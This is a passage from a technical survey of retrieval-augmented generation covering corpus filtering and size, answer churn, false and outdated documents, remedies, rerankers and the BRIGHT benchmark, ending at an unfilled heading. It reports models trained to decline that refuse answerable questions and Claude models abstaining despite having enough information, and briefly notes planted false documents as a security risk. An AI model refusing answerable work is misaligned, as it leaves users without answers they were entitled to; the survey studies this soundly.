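Fang and colleagues do not establish the reason. A narrow selection may deprive a model in training of variety, because it has to learn language, facts and reasoning from the same text. A trained reader model only needs a useful passage. FineWeb-Edu also has an advantage on MMLU because educational pages suit exam questions, so the result might not hold for questions about films or current events.

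General-purpose quality filters may matter less. Shao and colleagues filtered MassiveDS documents by language, whitespace and proportion of letters and digits, and found little effect. They suspect the creators of the source collections had already applied similar filters.

### A refined corpus with no better answers

Cleaning can also make a corpus more pleasant to read without making it more useful. *Corpus Quality Improves, Retrieval Utility Does Not* (Shin and Kim, 2026) studied a system that turns recorded conference talks into question-and-answer pairs. Shin and Kim used 40 Korean sessions on medicine and finance and switched two optional stages on and off. In one stage, a language model corrects the transcript by comparing it with two other transcripts of the same recording. In the other, a model filters the finished pairs and rewrites or drops the weak ones.

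Four language models and six human experts rated a sample from each of the four resulting corpora on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers then used each corpus for retrieval with six small models, placing three pairs in the prompt for each of 115 questions. A partly correct answer counted as half a correct one.

| Corpus | Rating by models | Rating by experts | Score with retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
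| None | – | – | 0.231 |
| Pairs from the wrong subject | – | – | 0.100 |
| Neither stage | 3.81 | 3.36 | 0.767 |
| Corrected transcripts | 3.90 | 3.46 | 0.706 |
| Filtered pairs | 3.84 | 3.46 | 0.785 |
| Both stages | 3.99 | 3.58 | 0.748 |

Both groups of raters put the fully refined corpus first, but its retrieval score was slightly below that of the unrefined one. Shin and Kim had decided beforehand to treat a change of less than 0.045 as no real difference, and the 90% interval for this change, from −0.040 to +0.001, lies within that limit. Having the right corpus at all added more than half a point on a scale from 0 to 1. Pairs from the wrong subject gave worse results than no corpus.

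The loss from correcting transcripts is the only effect of either stage that remained significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons, but it depends heavily on which questions are included. The researchers excluded questions whose reference answers were worded much more like one corpus than another. Without this exclusion, the loss shrinks from 0.061 to 0.007. The finding that using both stages brings no gain is less sensitive to the exclusion, though at some settings of the rule the interval extends beyond the limit.

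The stages had little chance to add information. The filter left about two-thirds of the pairs unchanged and was instructed not to add facts. The recordings were also clear, so the original transcripts had few errors to correct. In all four corpora, about 36% of the pairs contained knowledge that neither of two leading models could produce unaided. Better Wikipedia extraction could still produce a large gain because recovering a lost table adds facts to the corpus, which polishing an answer does not. Correction might well improve retrieval with noisy recordings, where names and numbers are lost to transcription errors.

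### Does the gain level off?

Two of the main studies seem to disagree about how much enlarging the corpus helps. Shao and colleagues found that accuracy on factual questions was still rising when their corpus, MassiveDS, reached 1.4 trillion tokens. Singh and colleagues found that a corpus with one token per model parameter already gave a median of 91% of the largest gain they observed, and that corpora up to 20 times larger added only the rest.

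Part of the disagreement comes from how the results are expressed. In the scaling law that Singh and colleagues fitted to perplexity, the benefit of a corpus with R tokens is proportional to log(1 + ηR/10⁹). On every benchmark, the fitted η reached one million, the highest value they allowed. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the natural logarithm is then

log(1 + 10⁶ · 1) ≈ 13.8 with 1 billion tokens, and
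log(1 + 10⁶ · 20) ≈ 16.8 with 20 billion.

The formula predicts that the smaller corpus gives 82% of the benefit of the larger one. The observed share is 91%, which suggests that real gains flatten somewhat faster than predicted. The formula has no ceiling, and each doubling of the corpus adds about 0.7, or 5% of the benefit from the first billion tokens. Its curve rises steeply and then looks almost flat when plotted against the number of tokens, but it looks like steady growth on the logarithmic axis that Shao and colleagues use.

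The range of corpus sizes also matters. MassiveDS contains about 200 tokens for each parameter of Llama 2 7B, ten times the highest ratio that Singh and colleagues tested. If their formula held that far, a corpus of 7 billion tokens would provide 75% of the benefit of all 1.4 trillion. Increasing the corpus 200-fold would add the remaining 25%, which would still be a visible gain. This extrapolates far beyond the tested range, but it shows that early gains are compatible with further gains from a larger corpus.

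The measures also differ. For the smallest model, one token per parameter means a corpus of 30 million tokens, or roughly 33,000 passages, which is too small a sample of the web to contain the answers to many factual questions. The early drop in perplexity probably comes largely from passages that make the right answer more likely by introducing the topic and its vocabulary, without stating the answer. Accuracy on TriviaQA depends more on finding the fact itself, and a larger corpus keeps adding facts. But the choice of measure can't explain everything, because accuracy also stopped improving measurably after about five of the twelve parts in the experiments with ClueWeb22 pages.

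The sources may explain more of the difference. The smaller versions of MassiveDS were random samples, so a 1% sample contained only about 1% of Wikipedia. Larger samples covered more of the articles behind Natural Questions. The 2018 Wikipedia and the full corpus had equal scores, which suggests that a developer who included all of Wikipedia from the start would already have that part of the gain. Singh and colleagues took all their text from DCLM, where each new sample of web pages resembles the last. When Fang and colleagues added DCLM pages to a complete Wikipedia, accuracy on SimpleQA barely changed.

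Duplicates can also make accuracy level off as the sample grows. A larger sample is more likely to include several copies of the same text, and those copies can fill the few places for retrieved passages in the prompt. Shao and colleagues found that removing duplicates kept accuracy on Natural Questions rising for longer.

The logarithmic form and the wider range are enough to reconcile the two main results. The effects of measure and source are plausible, but nobody has tested them by tracking both perplexity and accuracy on the same corpora over the full range of sizes. If gains grow with the logarithm of size, each equal improvement requires doubling the corpus again, and adding a few billion tokens of well-chosen text would improve answers with far fewer resources.

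### Stable averages and changing answers

Average accuracy can also stay nearly level while many individual answers change. In *Same Agent, Different Answers*, Ning and Li (2026) expanded an index of FineWeb pages from one part to seven and compared DeepSeek V4 Flash's answers to 400 Natural Questions items. The model always received the top eight documents. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell only from 16.6% to 15.1%.

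A language model may word an answer differently, or change it altogether, even when the corpus stays the same. Ning and Li therefore collected two answers per question from each corpus, and a language model judged which answers meant the same. The measure of interest is

excess churn = agreement within a corpus − agreement between corpora.

Answers from the same corpus agreed 89.1% of the time and answers from different corpora 78.9%, so the excess churn, meaning the disagreement added by changing the corpus, was 10.25 points. About half of the 21.1% disagreement between corpora is the model's ordinary variation. For 40 of the 400 questions, the two answers from the small corpus agreed with each other, as did the two from the large corpus, but the small-corpus answers contradicted the large-corpus ones.

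Some of these changes were improvements. With the small corpus, the model answered that it didn't know who plays Jill Bigelow in the television series *Line of Duty*, but with the large one it correctly named Polly Walker. Other answers got worse. When asked for the name of Darth Vader's Star Destroyer, the model gave the *Devastator* with the small corpus, which matched the reference answer, and the *Executor*, a different ship, with the large one. Some questions had no fixed answer, such as one that asked for the top three horses in the Grand National without giving a year.

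The nearly constant accuracy is not very surprising, because exact match is a coarse measure that can fail a long answer containing the right name. In 35 of the 40 stable changes, none of the answers matched the reference, so these changes could not affect the score. Grading by meaning might have shown a larger gain or loss.

The effect was smaller on TriviaQA, where excess churn was 2.1 points across 200 questions and exact matches rose by 1.25 points. On 100 of the Natural Questions items, the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro had an excess churn of 8.75 points, and its exact matches rose by 3 points.

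The prompt holds only eight documents, so each new one pushes another out. On Natural Questions, an average of only 1.2 of the eight stayed the same after the expansion. Ning and Li added the parts in only one order, and a different order might have changed other answers. These general web pages were also a poor match for the questions. V4 Flash scored higher without retrieval than with it at every corpus size. Without retrieval, it scored 17.6% on Natural Questions and 68.3% on TriviaQA, compared with 15.1% and 63.8% with the largest corpus. Answers might change less in a system whose corpus reliably contains what its users ask about.

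## What false and outdated documents cost

A model can ignore a useless passage and still answer from its parametric knowledge, but a false passage on the right topic supplies an answer that competes with that knowledge. If the model readily follows retrieved passages, its accuracy improves a lot when they are true and drops a lot when they are false. Relying on them less reduces the harm from false passages, but the model then also misses corrections it needed.

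Suppose the search always finds one relevant passage, and a share f of these passages is false. The accounting formula then becomes (1 − f)·a + f·w, where a and w are the reader's accuracy with a true and a false passage. If c is its accuracy without retrieval, retrieval stops helping when f reaches

f* = (a − c) / (a − w).

The table shows two invented readers that both score 60% without retrieval.

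| Share of false passages | Trusting reader (a = 95%, w = 20%) | Sceptical reader (a = 80%, w = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 80% |
| 20% | 80% | 74% |
| 40% | 65% | 68% |
| 60% | 50% | 62% |

The trusting reader does better than the sceptical reader as long as fewer than a third of the passages are false. Its gain becomes a loss when 47% are false, compared with 67% for the sceptical reader.

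### Four kinds of corruption

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, measured how much corrupted documents hurt five models' performance on 700 MMLU questions. They turned every question in the MMLU test set into a short reference article. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, then wrote 12 corrupted versions of each article, covering four kinds of corruption at three levels of severity.

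Factual corruption replaces the right answer with a wrong option. Contradiction keeps the right answer but adds a statement that another option is correct. A numeric typo changes a figure in the right answer, for example from 100 to 1000, and leaves that answer marked as correct. Relevance poisoning only adds two or three off-topic sentences.

In each test, the search could return documents of only one kind and severity, and the top five went into the prompt. In a further test, the search covered all the versions together. The prompt contained no instruction to doubt the passages or look for inconsistencies. The table averages the three severities, and its last row applies the break-even formula to factual corruption.

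| Documents | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3 32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 78.6% | 77.1% | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Clean | 99.4% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100.0% | 98.6% |
| Factual corruption | 52.2% | 74.7% | 50.4% | 29.9% | 27.2% |
| Contradiction | 51.0% | 89.2% | 65.0% | 42.1% | 31.7% |
| Numeric typo | 92.2% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 92.5% | 88.6% |
| Relevance poisoning | 98.2% | 99.3% | 98.9% | 99.0% | 94.0% |
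| All versions mixed | 82.4% | 95.0% | 91.3% | 81.6% | 74.7% |
| Break-even share | 27% | 84% | 46% | 24% | 79% |

Factual corruption pushed all five models below their accuracy without retrieval, and contradictions did the same to every model except Opus 4.6. The severity of the factual corruption made little difference. Contradictions harmed four of the models most at the middle severity level. Sonnet 4, for example, scored 41.1% at that level and about 56% at the other two. No human checked the severity levels, so this pattern may reflect how Claude 3 Haiku wrote the texts.

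A model's accuracy without retrieval was a poor guide to how well it resisted false documents. Qwen3 32B scored 4.5 points above Opus 4.6 without retrieval, but 45 points below it with factually corrupted documents. Llama 3.1 8B scored even lower than Qwen3 with false documents, but a much larger share of the documents could be false before retrieval lowered its accuracy, because its accuracy without retrieval was already so low.

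Opus 4.6's score without retrieval is suspiciously low, given that it is a newer and stronger model than Sonnet 4. The scoring program took the first letter from A to D in each response as the answer, so it may have misread some responses. If the model's true accuracy without retrieval were 90%, its break-even share would be 39% instead of 84%.

These documents are also unlike ordinary passages. Each one repeats the exam question, lists the options and presents one of them as established knowledge, the right one if the document is clean and a wrong one if it is factually corrupted. Passages that leave more for the reader to work out should produce smaller gains and probably smaller losses. The two milder kinds of corruption still mark the right answer, so they test whether a reader can cope with clutter in a useful document, which is easier than coping with a useless one.

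The mixed test is closer to a neglected corpus. About 79% of the retrieved documents were corrupted, but some kinds of corruption left the right answer intact. If the four kinds of corruption appeared equally often, roughly 60% of the retrieved documents gave only the right answer, 20% gave only a wrong one and 20% gave both. Even so, Sonnet 4 and Qwen3 32B scored slightly lower than they did without retrieval.

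### False passages and useless ones

Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, compared false passages with useless ones. They tested three open models on 1,142 questions about facts, everyday reasoning and moral judgement. A false passage relevant to the question lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 points. Irrelevant true passages, false passages written for other questions and meaningless filler changed it by at most six points, with one exception of 19 points. Most of the harm therefore came from relevant false statements rather than the extra text. Rewriting a false statement as propaganda, rumour or satire made little difference.

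Two judge models confirmed that only 27% to 48% of these passages, depending on the test, supported the intended wrong answer. Yang and colleagues report checking only the format of their passages, so some of those may not have been misleading either. That could explain why Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B still scored 27% to 30% with factual corruption, when a model that copied every false answer would score close to zero.

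*Task Matters* (2025) found that passages conflicting with a model's own knowledge lowered accuracy even on tasks that required only that knowledge, though less plausible passages made it easier for models to rely on it.

Misleading text on the web is often subtler than a correct answer swapped for a wrong one. In *Worse than Zero-shot?*, Zeng, Gupta and colleagues (2025) collected 2,648 claims by American presidential candidates, with verdicts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Their corpus was 16,331 documents from Reddit. All eight models they tested judged the claims less accurately with retrieval, although the researchers warned them in the prompts that the context might be wrong. With five documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 74.5% to 68.6%, and that of OpenAI's o4-mini from 63.7% to 63.1%.

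These models date from 2025 or earlier. Political claims are also a hard case, because people on forums tend to argue about them without settling them. In the corpus, 16% of documents helped a model reach the right verdict, 11% misled it, and 72% did neither, so the search had little good evidence to find.

### Outdated documents

A document can also become false when the facts change. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy, each with official sources for the old and new positions. They gave models an outdated document and counted how many previously correct answers became wrong.

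With a neutral prompt that gave the document's year, Llama 3.1 8B lost 30% of its correct answers on the medical questions and Qwen2.5 7B lost 37%. With an instruction to follow the document over prior knowledge, the losses rose to 66% and 75%. The much stronger GPT-5.5 lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers, apparently under the same instruction. A model that follows this instruction is arguably doing what the user asked, so the neutral prompt gives a fairer estimate of the risk.

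Because the models readily follow documents, they also benefit from up-to-date ones. Qwen2.5 7B answered 51 of the 87 medical questions correctly without retrieval and 86 with an up-to-date document.

Giving a document's date does not solve the problem. For 50 reversals of guidance, Ahmed and colleagues kept the document and question the same and changed only the date on which the model was supposed to be answering. The document was valid on one date and outdated on the other. Qwen2.5 72B and Llama 3.1 70B switched from the old answer to the new one in only six and seven of the 50 cases. When the prompt stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, they switched in 47 to 50 cases. Smaller models improved much less.

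With accurate dates, a reranker that favoured recent documents reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 points when choosing among one current and two outdated documents. It did little without dates, and wrong dates could make it rank outdated text above current text. The newest document was always the right one in this test, so the result doesn't show how much harm the reranker would do when an older document is better.

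### Machine-written text

A corpus collected from the web will also include text written by language models. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) started with ten web pages for each of 1,000 search questions and gradually added articles written by GPT-5 nano, a small model. When these articles made up 67% of the documents, they filled about 80% of the top ten results, but answer accuracy stayed near its starting level of 68%.

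The articles combined material from the original pages, and a judge model rated 67% of them correct, compared with 52% of the originals. Machine-written text is therefore not necessarily less accurate, but many apparently separate sources may repeat the same few pages, including their errors. In simulations, *RAG Collapse* (2026) also found that a model's own articles had a disproportionate influence on its responses.

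Yu and colleagues repeated the test with articles that contained deliberately altered facts. With keyword search, these articles took 19% of the top ten places, and accuracy fell by 2.6 points. Using a language model as the ranker kept nearly all of them out. Attackers can also plant false documents, a known security risk for any corpus that accepts text from outsiders.

### What the remedies cost

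The simplest remedy is a warning in the prompt. Becker and colleagues had three copies of a model debate a question and vote. When all three had read a false passage, adding one sentence saying that the information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points. With true passages or none, the warning changed accuracy by −6 to +3 points, none of these changes being statistically distinguishable from zero. Adding a separate agent to list unsupported claims before the vote never raised accuracy.

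But much of the problem remains even when the model is warned. In *When Context Misleads*, Jin, Yang and Chen (2026) tested five open models on three benchmarks with sound passages and three with passages that supported a wrong answer. The table shows results averaged over the five models. In every row except the first, the prompt included a warning that the passages might be misleading.

| Method | Sound passages | False passages |
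|---|---|---|
| No passages | 43.7% | 68.0% |
| Warning only | 81.6% | 25.8% |
| Separate agents that compare passages | 63.1% | 47.3% |
| A rule based on the model's confidence in its own answer | 55.9% | 57.2% |
| Adjusted word probabilities | 78.0% | 59.6% |

When the passages were sound, models given the warning scored almost as well as when they were told to follow the passages strictly, except Mistral 7B, which scored about three points lower. When the passages were false, models given the warning still did far worse than they did with no passages.

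The method with separate agents comes from Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*. Each copy of the model reads one document, and another copy compares their answers over up to three rounds. In the original tests on conflicting documents, this raised the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B from 27.3% to 43.1%. In tests by Jin and colleagues, the method lost 18 points when the passages were sound.

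Their own method adjusts the probability of each word w as the model writes:

p(w) ∝ p_prompt(w) · (p_passage(w) / p_memory(w))^λ.

p_prompt comes from the ordinary prompt, p_passage from a prompt that tells the model to follow the passage, and p_memory from prompts without the passage. A negative λ shifts the answer towards memory, and λ stays near zero when the passage and memory agree. The method needs access to the model's word probabilities and has to run the model several times in parallel.

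A remedy helps overall only if false passages are common enough for its gains on them to outweigh its losses on sound ones. Compared with a warning alone, the agents lose 18.4 points on sound passages and gain 21.5 on false ones, so they help only when more than 46% of questions come with false passages. The threshold is about 45% for the confidence rule and about 10% for the adjusted probabilities. These figures favour methods that rely on the model's memory, because the false passages mostly contradicted facts the models had already learned. For recent events or a company's internal records, the same methods could reject the passages that matter most.

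Training a model to decline when it lacks evidence can also make it decline questions it could have answered correctly. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested a 7-billion-parameter model before and after such training. The share of unanswerable questions it correctly declined rose from 57.0% to 89.7%, but its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 57.9% to 24.5%, and it attempted only 42.7% of them. Before the training, it had correctly answered about half of the answerable questions it later declined.

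Larger commercial models face the same trade-off. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 noticed every contradiction between passages and abstained. It also reports that Claude models were the most likely to abstain when they had enough information to answer.

Developers can also look for contradictions before anyone asks a question. González and Díaz (2026), in *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, use a language model to extract each fact in a corpus as an entity, a relation and a value. Their program flags any pair of documents that give different values for the same entity and relation. Retrieval scores can't reveal these conflicts, since contradictory passages may be equally similar to the question. The audit adds no work when the system answers a question, but someone still has to decide which document is right, and the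 audit misses any error that every document repeats.

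## How retrievers, rerankers and the number of documents change the gain

A search can fill the prompt with unhelpful documents even if every document in the corpus is true. Developers can replace the retriever, rerank its results, or change k, the number of passages the reader receives. In the accounting formula, a better search raises h, the share of questions with a useful passage in the prompt. A larger k also raises h, but it can lower a and b, the reader's accuracy with and without such a passage.

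### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

A retriever puts the most promising passages first, so each additional passage is less likely to help than the one before. In experiments by Karpukhin and colleagues, extending the list from 20 passages to 100 brought in the answer for only another 7% of questions, but the extra passages would lengthen the prompt for every question. The reader has to find the useful passage among more passages, which lowers a. When no passage is useful, the longer prompt also contains more wrong answers, which lowers b.

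The table shows an invented reader that scores 50% without retrieval.

| Passages (k) | h | a | b | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 85% | 42% | 61.4% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 82% | 40% | 69.4% |
| 20 | 0.85 | 74% | 36% | 68.3% |
| 50 | 0.92 | 66% | 32% | 63.3% |

Going from 5 to 20 passages raises h by 0.15, which would add 0.15 · (82 − 40) = 6.3 points if a and b stayed the same. But a drops by 8 points, which subtracts 0.85 · 8 = 6.8 points, and b drops by 4, which subtracts 0.15 · 4 = 0.6, so accuracy falls by 1.1 points.

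Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and three smaller open models on Natural Questions with two retrievers, keyword search and an embedding model called e5. With e5, every model's accuracy rose at first as more documents were added, then either fell sharply or levelled off. With keyword search, accuracy generally kept rising or fell only slightly. The results on PopQA were similar.

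Oddly, e5 was the better retriever. Its top 40 passages included a relevant one for 90% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 73% for keyword search. One reason the curves differ may be that a weaker retriever ranks the useful passage lower, so a longer list still brings in new answers. The other reason is the kind of mistakes a good retriever makes.

### Hard negatives from a good retriever

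To isolate those mistakes, Jin and colleagues gave the reader model one passage with the right answer and a growing number of passages without it. The added passages came from keyword search, a random draw, e5 or a weaker embedding model. Adding more of them generally lowered accuracy, and those from e5, the best retriever, lowered it most. Gemini 1.5 Pro handled random passages well but not retrieved ones.

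A stronger retriever's mistakes are more harmful because they are closer to being right. For a question about who won a prize in 2014, an embedding model might return a passage about the 2013 winner, which contains a plausible but wrong name. A passage that only repeats some words of the question is easier to dismiss. Tests that hide one fact in a long stretch of unrelated text therefore overstate how reliable language models are with real search results.

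The order of the passages matters too, because many models make better use of the beginning and end of a prompt than of the middle. Jin and colleagues put the best passages at the two ends, so six passages ranked 1 to 6 would appear in the order 1, 3, 5, 6, 4, 2. This ordering made almost no difference with short lists but clearly improved accuracy with long ones.

Training the reader also helped. The researchers trained three models on 50,000 questions with real search results, including hard negatives. On nine other datasets, these models scored higher than the ordinary chat versions with retrieval, and their accuracy changed less as k grew. Accuracy rose further when the training also taught a model to write down which passages were relevant before answering. The fall at large k is therefore partly due to the reader, and training can reduce it.

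All of these readers date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may handle longer lists better. In *BM25 Wins at Scale*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3.6 27B, a 2026 model, on questions about a company's documents. It scored 83.0% with the ten best chunks from keyword search and between 81% and 82% with the five best, in separate runs on about 150 questions. Using ten chunks instead of five did not lower accuracy, but ten is too few to show whether a longer list would.

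### Three passages or ten

Lyu and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with three passages and with ten from their CompactDS corpus. The MMLU and GPQA columns combine the published scores for separate subjects.

| Setting | MMLU | MMLU Pro | AGI Eval | MATH | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 68.9 | 39.8 | 56.2 | 46.9 | 29.9 | 48.3 |
| Three passages | 73.6 | 49.1 | 60.2 | 55.1 | 32.4 | 54.1 |
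| Ten passages | 75.3 | 53.1 | 58.9 | 55.9 | 32.4 | 55.1 |
| With language-model reranking | 77.2 | 54.6 | 59.5 | 53.0 | 35.9 | 56.0 |

The first three passages provide 5.8 points of the average gain, and the next seven add one more point. Most of that extra point comes from MMLU Pro, where the reader answered 56 more of the 1,400 questions correctly. On AGI Eval it answered about ten fewer of the 800 questions correctly, which could easily be chance. A developer who expects exam questions like those in MMLU Pro would choose ten passages, but these results don't suggest that the same number of passages suits every task.

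A single passage may not be enough. In experiments by Fang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B scored 73.7% on MMLU when given only a reranker's top result, four points lower than when given a longer reranked list.

The quality of the embeddings matters about as much as going from three passages to ten. When Lyu and colleagues tested the two stages of their search separately, the approximate search alone averaged 53.8. Rechecking its candidates exactly with the same embedding model gave 53.6, so correcting the approximation brought no benefit. Rechecking them with a larger embedding model raised the average to 55.1. Compressing the index from 456 to 125 gigabytes lowered the average by one point.

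### What a reranker adds

The reranker in the table is Llama 3.1 8B itself, which graded each passage's helpfulness before answering. Reranking raised its scores by 1.9 points on MMLU and 1.5 on MMLU Pro, but the model solved 20 fewer of the 700 MATH problems. Reranking passages from Google Search also lowered its MATH score, by 1.2 points.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that the grading prompt is at fault because it asks for a grade without reasoning, while the model reasons at length when it solves the problem. It is hard to tell whether a theorem will be useful before starting the proof. An 8B model may also be too weak a judge. The paper describes GPQA as another benchmark where reranking struggled, but the published scores show 16 more correct answers out of 448 with reranking.

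Fang and colleagues used a dedicated reranker with only 0.6 billion parameters, then combined retrieval with self-consistency, which samples several answers and takes the most common one. The reader was again Llama 3.1 8B, but this time it wrote out its reasoning on every benchmark.

| Method | MMLU | SimpleQA | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 71.6 | 1.5 | 48.7 | 30.6 |
| Self-consistency alone | 75.3 | – | 55.9 | 31.4 |
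| Retrieval | 76.6 | 65.7 | 56.7 | 33.2 |
| Retrieval and reranker | 77.7 | 74.0 | 56.8 | 34.8 |
| The same with self-consistency | 81.0 | – | 64.3 | 36.1 |
| The same with varied passages | 82.1 | – | 64.4 | 36.8 |

The reranker added 8.3 points on SimpleQA, 1.1 on MMLU and almost nothing on MATH-500. This may be because it processes the question and passage together, which helps it identify passages that state the answer. A passage can give the name or date needed to answer a factual question, but passages seldom answer mathematics questions so directly.

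### Sampling several answers

Self-consistency and retrieval improve scores almost independently. On MMLU, self-consistency alone adds 3.7 points, and retrieval with the reranker adds 6.1. Together they add 9.4, close to the 9.8 that the separate gains sum to. On MATH-500, the combined gain is 15.6 points, and the separate gains sum to 15.3. The two methods probably correct different errors. The majority vote in self-consistency removes errors that appear in a minority of attempts, while a retrieved passage can supply information missing from all of them.

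The full set of methods raises MMLU by 10.5 points, MATH-500 by 15.7 and GPQA by 6.2. Only part of this gain comes from retrieval, because the set includes self-consistency (majority voting over several sampled answers), which also works without retrieval. Compared with self-consistency alone, the gains are 6.8, 8.5 and 5.4 points. Likewise, retrieval accounts for only part of the 11-fold compute multiplier that Fang and colleagues calculate for the full set on MMLU, since self-consistency alone gives a multiplier of 2.1.

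The last row of the table shows results when the passages vary between attempts. One technique chooses passages that are relevant but unlike those already chosen, so the prompt doesn't repeat the same text. Another gives each attempt a random subset of the passages, so a hard negative that misleads the reader affects only some of the votes. These techniques added about a point on MMLU and less on the other two benchmarks.

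MATH-500 answers can be written in many forms, so a model has to judge which of the sampled answers agree. When GPT-4.1 mini judged agreement instead of Llama, the score without retrieval rose from 55.9% to 62.2%, and the score with the full set of methods rose from 64.4% to 71.8%. Some of this improvement may come from GPT-4.1 mini recognising correct answers, and not only from judging which ones agree.

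Agreement among repeated answers can also help choose a document. Fang and colleagues had the reader answer each question several times with each document separately, then kept the answer from the document that produced the most consistent responses. This reached 77.6% on MMLU, compared with 73.7% for the reranker's top document. The comparison favours the new method because the reranker's score does not include repeated sampling, and self-consistency without any documents already gives 75.3%. The method also takes far more computation than voting with all the documents in the prompt, which scored 81.0%. A document that clearly states a false answer could also make the reader consistent, though MMLU is unlikely to expose this weakness.

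### How much better selection could do

The oracle reranker described earlier gives an idea of how much accuracy the reader loses because the search fails to select better passages. For each question, Lyu and colleagues used it to pick the three passages, out of 100 candidates, that most raised the reader's probability of the correct answer.

| Reader and passages | MMLU | MMLU Pro | AGI Eval | Average |
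|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, no retrieval | 68.9 | 39.8 | 56.2 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, oracle passages | 85.6 | 63.1 | 65.0 | 71.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, no retrieval | 81.5 | 57.8 | 71.1 | 70.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, ordinary retrieval | 84.3 | 65.4 | 72.2 | 74.0 |

The 8B model's best results with ordinary retrieval on each benchmark average 63.0, which captures about half of the oracle's 16.2-point gain. With oracle passages, the 8B model beats the 70B model without retrieval on two of the three benchmarks. Ordinary retrieval puts the 70B model ahead again on average. The oracle's relative gain is about 30%, slightly below the 32.6% in the paper.

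The oracle probably overstates what a real reranker could achieve, because it can select passages that help only by chance. Any text in the prompt shifts the reader's probabilities a little, and with 100 passages, some will happen to raise the probability of the right option. If 100 useless passages changed that probability at random, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best of them would raise it by about 12.5 points on average. A real reranker couldn't identify that passage without access to the answer.

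Luck can't explain the whole gain. On MMLU Pro, the same procedure did far worse with Google's passages than with those from CompactDS. If the gain came mostly from luck, two large pools should give more similar results, although Google's pool was sometimes smaller, which could account for some of the difference. Running the oracle on 100 random passages would directly measure how much luck contributes.

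In other ways, the oracle may underestimate the possible gain. It scores passages one at a time, so it can miss two that are useful only together, and it can't use a passage outside the 100 candidates.

Chen, Ma and colleagues ran a different kind of oracle test in *BrowseComp-Plus*, a benchmark of 830 questions that require many facts from different web pages. Human annotators checked which documents support each answer. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when it received all of those documents, and 35.4% when it had to search for them with a good retriever. Because the documents contain the evidence, lucky wording plays little part in the 93.5% score, but the oracle test also left out all hard negatives.

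Questions have six supporting documents on average, and the average document in the corpus is over 5,000 words long. GPT-4.1 could therefore still answer with a prompt of roughly 30,000 words, which suggests that misleading text does more harm than length. In the 2025 preprint of *BrowseComp-Plus*, Qwen3 32B, which is much weaker at searching, also reached 83.3% with the supporting documents. It failed on 6% of the questions because the documents didn't fit into its prompt.

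### When finding the passage takes reasoning

A useful passage may have little in common with the question on the surface. Someone whose program fails may need the documentation of a function that doesn't appear in the error message. *BRIGHT* (Su, Yen and colleagues, 2025) collects 1,398 such queries on subjects that include economics, psychology, mathematics and coding. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) explains that, for questions from the Stack Exchange forums, the relevant passages come from pages that good answers link to. Annotators also searched Google for pages on the same topic that don't help answer the question, and added them as hard negatives.

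BRIGHT scores a search by nDCG@10, which rewards it for placing relevant passages high in the top ten. *DecisionRank* (2026) gives the formula as

nDCG@10 = (1 / IDCG) · Σ g_r / log₂(r + 1),

where the sum runs over ranks r from 1 to 10, g_r is the relevance of the passage at rank r, and IDCG is the sum for a perfect ordering. Suppose a query has two relevant passages, each with a relevance of 1. A perfect search puts them first and second, for a sum of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63. If they appear first and fourth, the sum is 1.43 and the score is 0.88. If they appear fifth and tenth, the score drops to 0.41. Researchers often multiply these scores by 100.

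A retriever that scored 59.0 on a standard set of search tasks scored only 18.0 on BRIGHT. Su and colleagues raised scores on BRIGHT by up to 12.2 points by adding explicit reasoning about the query to the search. Better rankings also led to better answers, as passages from the best retriever raised question-answering accuracy by more than 6.6 points.

By the end of August 2025, the top score on the benchmark's public leaderboard was about 46, according to *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025). All the leading systems used a language model to expand the query, rerank the results or both. *Decision Models as Rerankers* (November 2026) reports 26.3 for the best reranker it tested and 23.5 for the best dedicated rerankers, on the same scale. A reranker's score depends on the list it receives, so these lower scores don't show that search got worse.

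A reranker can worsen the results of a good first search. In tests reported in *DecisionRank*, an 8B reranker from the Qwen3 family raised the average score on seven ordinary search datasets from 43.7 to 55.6 but lowered the score on BRIGHT from 30.6 to 27.2. On a set of medical queries that also require reasoning, the same reranker raised the score from 24.7 to 37.0. The first search on BRIGHT used queries that GPT-4 had expanded with reasoning, while the reranker received only the original question. This mismatch is therefore a plausible cause of the loss, though the first search on BRIGHT also used a retriever trained for this type of query.

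*Compute Allocation for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval Agents* (Apparaju and Gupta, 2026) compared Gemini 2.5 models of different strength. Using a stronger model to rerank added 7.5 points on BRIGHT, while using one to expand the query added only 1.1. Reranking 100 candidates instead of 10 improved the score by 21%. A developer with a limited budget can therefore use a weaker model to expand the query, and should use most of the computation for reranking.

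### The same agent with a different retriever

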